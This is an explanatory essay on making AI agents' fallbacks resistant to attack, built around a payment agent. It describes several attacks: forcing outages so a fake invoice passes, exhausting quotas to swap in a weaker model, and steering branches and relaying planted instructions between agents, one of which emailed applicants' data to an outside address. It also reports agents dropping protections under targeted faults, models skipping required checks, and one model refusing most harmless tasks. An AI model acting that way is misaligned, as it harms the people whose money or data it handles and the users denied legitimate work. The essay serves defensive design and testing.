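A test by Anthropic is stronger evidence. According to the software vendor Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was promoting a product that replaces most human approvals with this classifier, so an independent test would be more convincing.

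If a reviewer caught 13.6% of false invoices and approved the rest, the expected loss in the payment example would fall only from $10,400 to about $9,000. Even if the reviewer's time were free, the reviewer would have to catch at least 62% before asking cost less than stopping. The rate for coding commands may not apply to invoices, which finance staff might read more carefully. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests people pay more attention when a request covers a meaningful decision.

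Attackers can exploit this fatigue by causing many outages, so that the false invoice arrives among dozens of genuine ones. The Waymo power cut showed how quickly simultaneous requests can overwhelm the people meant to help. Asking only about invoices with changed bank details would keep the number of requests low.

A reviewer with plenty of time can still be deceived. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent hand over a full report of what it tried, which condition it couldn't meet and what the person has to decide. That helps only if the report makes clear that the registry never confirmed the bank details. The attacker may also contact the reviewer directly, for example by calling as the supplier to explain why the bank details have changed.

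## How to design a fallback that is not worth attacking

An attacker who wants money gains from forcing a fallback only if

*d* × *w* × *G* > *k*

As in the first section, *d* is the chance of forcing the fallback and *w* is the chance of passing false information through it. *G* is the attacker's gain from a successful attack, and *k* is the cost of trying. Designers can rarely reduce *d* much, because blocking a channel is easy, so most of the rules below reduce *w* or *G*. The rules follow the five stages of a fallback, from detecting a failure to returning to the trusted channel.

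### Turning bad replies into clear errors

The accounts agent should never see a raw reply from the registry. A small program between the two can check each reply and pass on either a complete answer or a named failure. If the agent asks for a supplier's past payments and the list arrives cut short, the program could return:

`{"status": "failed", "reason": "incomplete", "expected": 212, "received": 100}`

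Agents report explicit errors more honestly than damaged data, so the program should return an error when the list is missing rows. To make this check possible, the registry should supply the expected number of rows and sign it together with the list. Otherwise, an attacker who can shorten the list may also be able to change the count. The program should report refusals separately from timeouts, because only a timeout permits a fallback.

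The main drawback is that someone has to describe a complete reply for every tool. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) wrote similar descriptions for two sets of test tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and considered this a modest, one-time job. A strict checker can also give attackers a new way to trigger the fallback. For example, if it rejects any reply with an unusual character, an attacker could put that character in an invoice number that the registry repeats in its reply.

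### Choosing the fallbacks before anything fails

The company should decide which fallbacks the agent may use, and software outside the model should enforce the list. An agent that improvises will tend to take whatever route finishes the task, and an attacker can prepare that route in advance.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, sets an agent's options before the agent reads any untrusted text. It splits the agent into two language models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program containing every tool call the agent may make. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but cannot call tools. A prompt injection cannot add a step to the program because the program is already written. The agent also cannot respond to an outage by searching the web unless the program already includes that search.

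However, the program can contain branches, such as "if the registry fails, use the number on the invoice". An attacker who can block the registry can select that branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. Their example involves the content of a tool's reply, but an outage has the same effect. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can select any fallback on the list at any time, and remove those that would then be unsafe.

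A fixed plan makes agents less capable. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites another test in which CaMeL completed none of a set of open-ended tasks.

Sequeira and Iqbal's system instead learns an agent's normal behaviour from records of past runs and blocks actions that don't fit. It stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. This approach seems less suitable for fallbacks because outages are rare, so the records may not include a legitimate fallback. If they do, a fallback forced by an attacker may look the same. The threat model also excludes attackers who alter data on its way to the agent.

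### Labels that stay with the data

When the agent switches sources, it should record where the new information came from and keep that record attached to it. Otherwise, once an account number is in a payment form, nobody can tell whether it came from the registry or an email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks those labels against rules before each tool call.

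Labels can get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included the text in a request to the notification agent, which treats requests as trusted. The notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

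To prevent this, the defence splits each message between agents into two parts. One part is the instruction, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. Those values go in the other part, which is labelled and which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. In 949 attack attempts per model, prompt injection succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the split messages. The split reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. CaMeL ran without any rules about data in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about whether the defence would stop a false account number in an otherwise correct plan.

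A label should also name the model that did the work, because the model can change during a fallback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini became the fallback for ChatGPT subscribers who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the accounts agent had a similar arrangement, an attacker could use up its quota so that a weaker model would examine the invoice.

### Authority that falls with trust

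In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a rule for reducing a program's authority after it reads untrustworthy data. His low-water-mark rule gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. When a program reads data,

new level of program = min(old level of program, level of data)

The program may change only data at its new level or below. A program that has read an untrustworthy file therefore can't corrupt a trustworthy one.

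Suppose the registry has level 3, a signed copy of it has level 2, and invoice emails have level 1. Adding a new bank account requires level 3, paying an existing account requires level 2, and preparing a draft requires level 1. If the registry fails and the agent reads the copy instead, the agent drops to level 2. It can still pay existing accounts but can't add the attacker's, so blocking the registry removes the permission the attacker needs.

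Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from paying anyone, because the agent's first step is to read an invoice, which lowers it to level 1. Biba recognised that a program could lose access to data it needed and regain it only by restarting. He also described a milder version that blocks nothing but records the lowest level of data that could have influenced each item. A company could use that version to count how many payments depend on weak sources before enforcing a rule.

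Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, avoid the lockout by hiding untrusted data from the model. Their system, FIDES, stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass an invoice's reference number to a payment tool without reading the invoice. In the strictest version, FIDES allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if

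*ℓ*<sub>tool</sub> ⊔ *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub> = trusted

Here *ℓ*<sub>tool</sub> is the label on the choice of tool, *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> to *ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub> are the labels on the values the model passes to that tool, and ⊔ returns the less trusted of two labels. A company can relax the rule for some values, for example by accepting a payment reference from an untrusted invoice but requiring the account number to come from a trusted source.

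If the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, a second model without tools can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A prompt injection can then pass little to the agent, but a false "yes" can still do harm if the question is whether to accept new bank details.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Prompt injection succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never against FIDES with the rules on. The basic agent also had no successful attacks once it had to follow the rules. The rules therefore provided the security, and hiding the data let the agent finish more tasks under them:

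| Tasks completed without an attack | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel was the exception because the rules allowed many of its tools to work with untrusted data, while GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, though GPT-4o and o1 are both old models now.

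Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the task told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file and the rules blocked the resulting transaction. The accounts agent has the same job, so it can only stop unless it has a trusted source to check the invoice against. The perfect security result also depended on the researchers marking as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. A company would have to work out for itself which fields to mark.

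### Stored copies and separate backups

A stored copy of the registry is a safer fallback than the web if the agent can check who made it and when. The registry could export a signed copy every day, with a version number so that an attacker can't substitute an older one. The agent needs a clock that the attacker can't set back, or it may accept an expired copy.

Each kind of data should have its own expiry date. Suppose 2% of suppliers change banks in a year (an invented figure). A 30-day-old account number is then out of date about once in 600 cases, which may be acceptable for small payments. A 30-day-old list of frozen suppliers is much riskier, because the finance department may have frozen a supplier yesterday after discovering fraud. The company might let account numbers expire after 30 days and the list of frozen suppliers after one day.

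The agent must not treat an expired entry as if it had never existed. Stalloris exploited this mistake in internet routing. The accounts agent should remember that the supplier had a registered account even after the entry expires, much as a browser remembers that a site requires encryption. It can then hold an invoice that gives a different account number.

A backup is useful only if it keeps working when the main source fails. If the registry and its copy each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down 0.01% of the time. If they share a login service that fails 0.5% of the time, both are down at least 50 times as often. An attacker would look for that shared service. Two web searches can also share a weakness if both find the same false page.

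Adding a backup creates another system to protect. If the agent can pay when either of two sources confirms an account number, an attacker needs a false confirmation from only one of them. If both must confirm it, the attacker can stop payments by blocking one. The company could accept either source for small payments and require both for large ones.

### A simple controller that reads the same sensor

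Engineers use a related method, called runtime assurance, to supervise complex components such as vehicle controllers. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally steers the vehicle while a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe. For example, the Boeing 777 had a backup controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

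Suppose a driverless car approaches an obstacle at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *b*. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop if the distance to the obstacle is more than

*v*² / (2*b*)

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. The decision module lets the complex controller drive until the car is 40 m from an obstacle, then the simple controller brakes. The car stops in time whatever mistake the complex controller makes, so nobody has to verify the complex controller's software.

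But this guarantee holds only if the measured distance is correct. If an attacker adds 70 m to every reading, the sensor reports 100 m when the obstacle is 30 m away. The decision module does not switch, and the car crashes while the sensor still reports 70 m. Switching to a simple controller that used the same sensor would not have helped, because it would have received the same false distance. Engineers can add a safety margin for ordinary sensor errors, but an attacker may be able to produce an error that exceeds it.

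The decision module therefore needs a measurement that the attacker can't falsify through the same channel. If the car has two independent sensors and brakes when either reports danger, an attacker has to falsify both readings to cause a crash, but only one to make the car stop. This design makes crashes harder to cause but unnecessary stops easier.

The accounts agent needs a similar arrangement, with the language model as the complex controller and a short program that releases payments as the simple one. If that program gets the account number from the model's summary of the invoice, it depends on the same false data as the model. The program should read the number directly from the registry or the signed copy, and check its conditions immediately before each payment, as ARGUS does.

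### Returning to the trusted channel

When the registry comes back, the agent should authenticate it again and fetch new entries instead of resuming the old session. Otherwise, an attacker could end the outage by posing as the registry, much as a false GPS signal ended the failsafe in some drones. The agent should also recheck every payment it made during the outage, and delete or confirm anything it saved from a weaker source. Labels make this practical because the agent can search for everything it received during the outage.

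Published tests help little with this stage. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, for example through an agent's stored memory. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reviewer might have sorted some differently.

To avoid rapid switching, the agent could leave the registry after one failure and return after 30 minutes of correct replies. But an attacker who causes a failure every 20 minutes can then keep the agent on its fallback indefinitely, so the fallback has to be safe to use for days. Spending limits also shouldn't reset when the registry returns. If every outage came with a new $10,000 allowance, an attacker could cause ten short outages and try to steal $100,000.

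### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how their models should treat information from different sources. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its trust in a channel to the channel's security, and never to assume that any channel is completely secure. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information rather than as commands. If another agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone gave approval. Anthropic also wants Claude to say that it can't complete a task rather than get around a safeguard.

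OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first version, quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, had models treat tool outputs as untrusted by default and any instructions in them as information. OpenAI qualified this in October 2025, so models may now sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

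OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from different sources. Since September 2025 the levels have been root, system, developer, user and guideline, so tool outputs have no level of their own. OpenAI also wants agents to prefer reversible actions, and to minimise and disclose irreversible ones. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their limits.

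Rules about instructions don't protect the accounts agent from a fake invoice that contains no instructions. Anthropic's principle about channel security is more relevant, but it leaves the model to judge how secure each channel is, and during an outage the model often lacks the information to do that.

These documents state intentions, but the models' measured behaviour is mixed. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, prompt injection succeeded in 36.1% of attempts against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The newer models seem much better at ignoring planted instructions, but the attacks were not adapted to each model, and Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same test environment.

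It is also not enough for a model to ignore planted instructions, since some recent models in Liu and colleagues' tests went ahead without a required check. OpenAI's test suite for how well models follow the Model Spec includes conversations with tool messages, but these conversations are short, and an attack on a fallback can take many steps. A company should therefore not rely on a model's training to enforce its payment rules.

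### Testing with deliberate faults

Engineers usually test a fallback with fault injection, breaking parts of a system on purpose and watching how it responds. Netflix popularized the method with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down its servers at random. Random faults test reliability well, but an attacker chooses which part fails and when. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, agents dropped protections more often when the faults were targeted.

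A test of the accounts agent should run the same payment under four conditions:

- The registry works and the invoice is genuine.
- The registry fails and the invoice is genuine.
- The registry works and the invoice is fake.
- The registry fails and the invoice is fake.

The second condition reveals unnecessary stops, and the fourth tests the two-step attack. Testers should check where the money would have gone instead of relying on the agent's report. They should also vary the type of fault, how long it lasts and how it ends, then let an experienced attacker adapt the faults to the agent's responses. Ten tools, six types of fault and three timings produce 720 combinations across the four conditions, so most companies will have to start with the actions that could lose the most money.

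Existing benchmarks may need changes before they can test fallbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 of the 141 AssetOpsBench tasks because nobody could complete them as written, for example because the database lacked the requested dates. On those tasks, the grading model was scoring how an agent reported failure, and it might have favoured agents that tried another route. Removing them made sense in a study of prompt injection, but a test of fallbacks needs such tasks, with a grader that penalises unauthorised routes.

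If none of *n* independent attack attempts in a test succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 949 attempts, that is about 0.3%. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

### The payment agent, redesigned

In the redesigned system, the accounts agent can no longer send money itself. It prepares each payment, and a separate program uses the table below to decide whether to release it. The program treats an incomplete or malformed reply as a registry failure. The limits are examples that a company would adjust.

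| Channel state | Permitted source | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| The registry gives a complete, valid reply | Registry | Pay within the usual limits |
| The registry refuses access, or the supplier is on the frozen list | None | Hold the payment until the finance department releases it |
| The registry is down, and the account number matches a valid signed copy | Signed copy | Pay up to $10,000 per supplier per month |
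| The registry is down, and the account number differs from the copy | Signed copy, only for the supplier's phone number | Hold the payment while an employee calls the supplier; release it only after the registry confirms the account |
| The registry is down, and the copy is missing or expired | None | Prepare the payment, hold it, and warn the finance department before the due date |
| The registry has been back for less than 30 minutes | Registry, after new authentication | Keep the $10,000 limit and recheck payments made during the outage |
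| Any of the above | An authenticated finance employee | Freeze a supplier or payment immediately |

Suppose the attacker uses up the registry's quota and sends the fake invoice. The registry times out, so the program compares the invoice's account number with the one in the signed copy. They differ, and the program holds the payment. An employee calls the phone number in the signed copy, and the real supplier says it hasn't changed banks. If the attacker causes the lookup to return "[REDACTED]" instead of timing out, the result is the same, because the checker reports a failure. If the attacker waits until the copy expires, the program still holds the payment.

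The invented figures from the previous section give a rough idea of the redesign's cost. In a year with 19 accidental outages and one caused by an attacker, about one accidental outage would coincide with a genuine change of bank details, and holding that payment would cost about $4,000. Stopping payments in all 20 outages would cost $80,000, and paying in all of them would lose $50,000 to the attacker. In practice, the redesign would cost more than $4,000, because invoices above the limit also have to wait and someone has to maintain the copy and the checks.

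An attacker can still cause delays. The list of frozen suppliers expires after a day, so a longer outage stops all payments. A company that fears disruption more than fraud could extend that period, at the risk of paying a supplier that the finance department has just frozen.

The design also assumes that the registry is correct. If the attacker persuades an employee to enter new bank details while everything is working, the registry will confirm the false account and the next signed copy will include it. The company therefore needs to verify changes to the registry at least as carefully as payments made during an outage.
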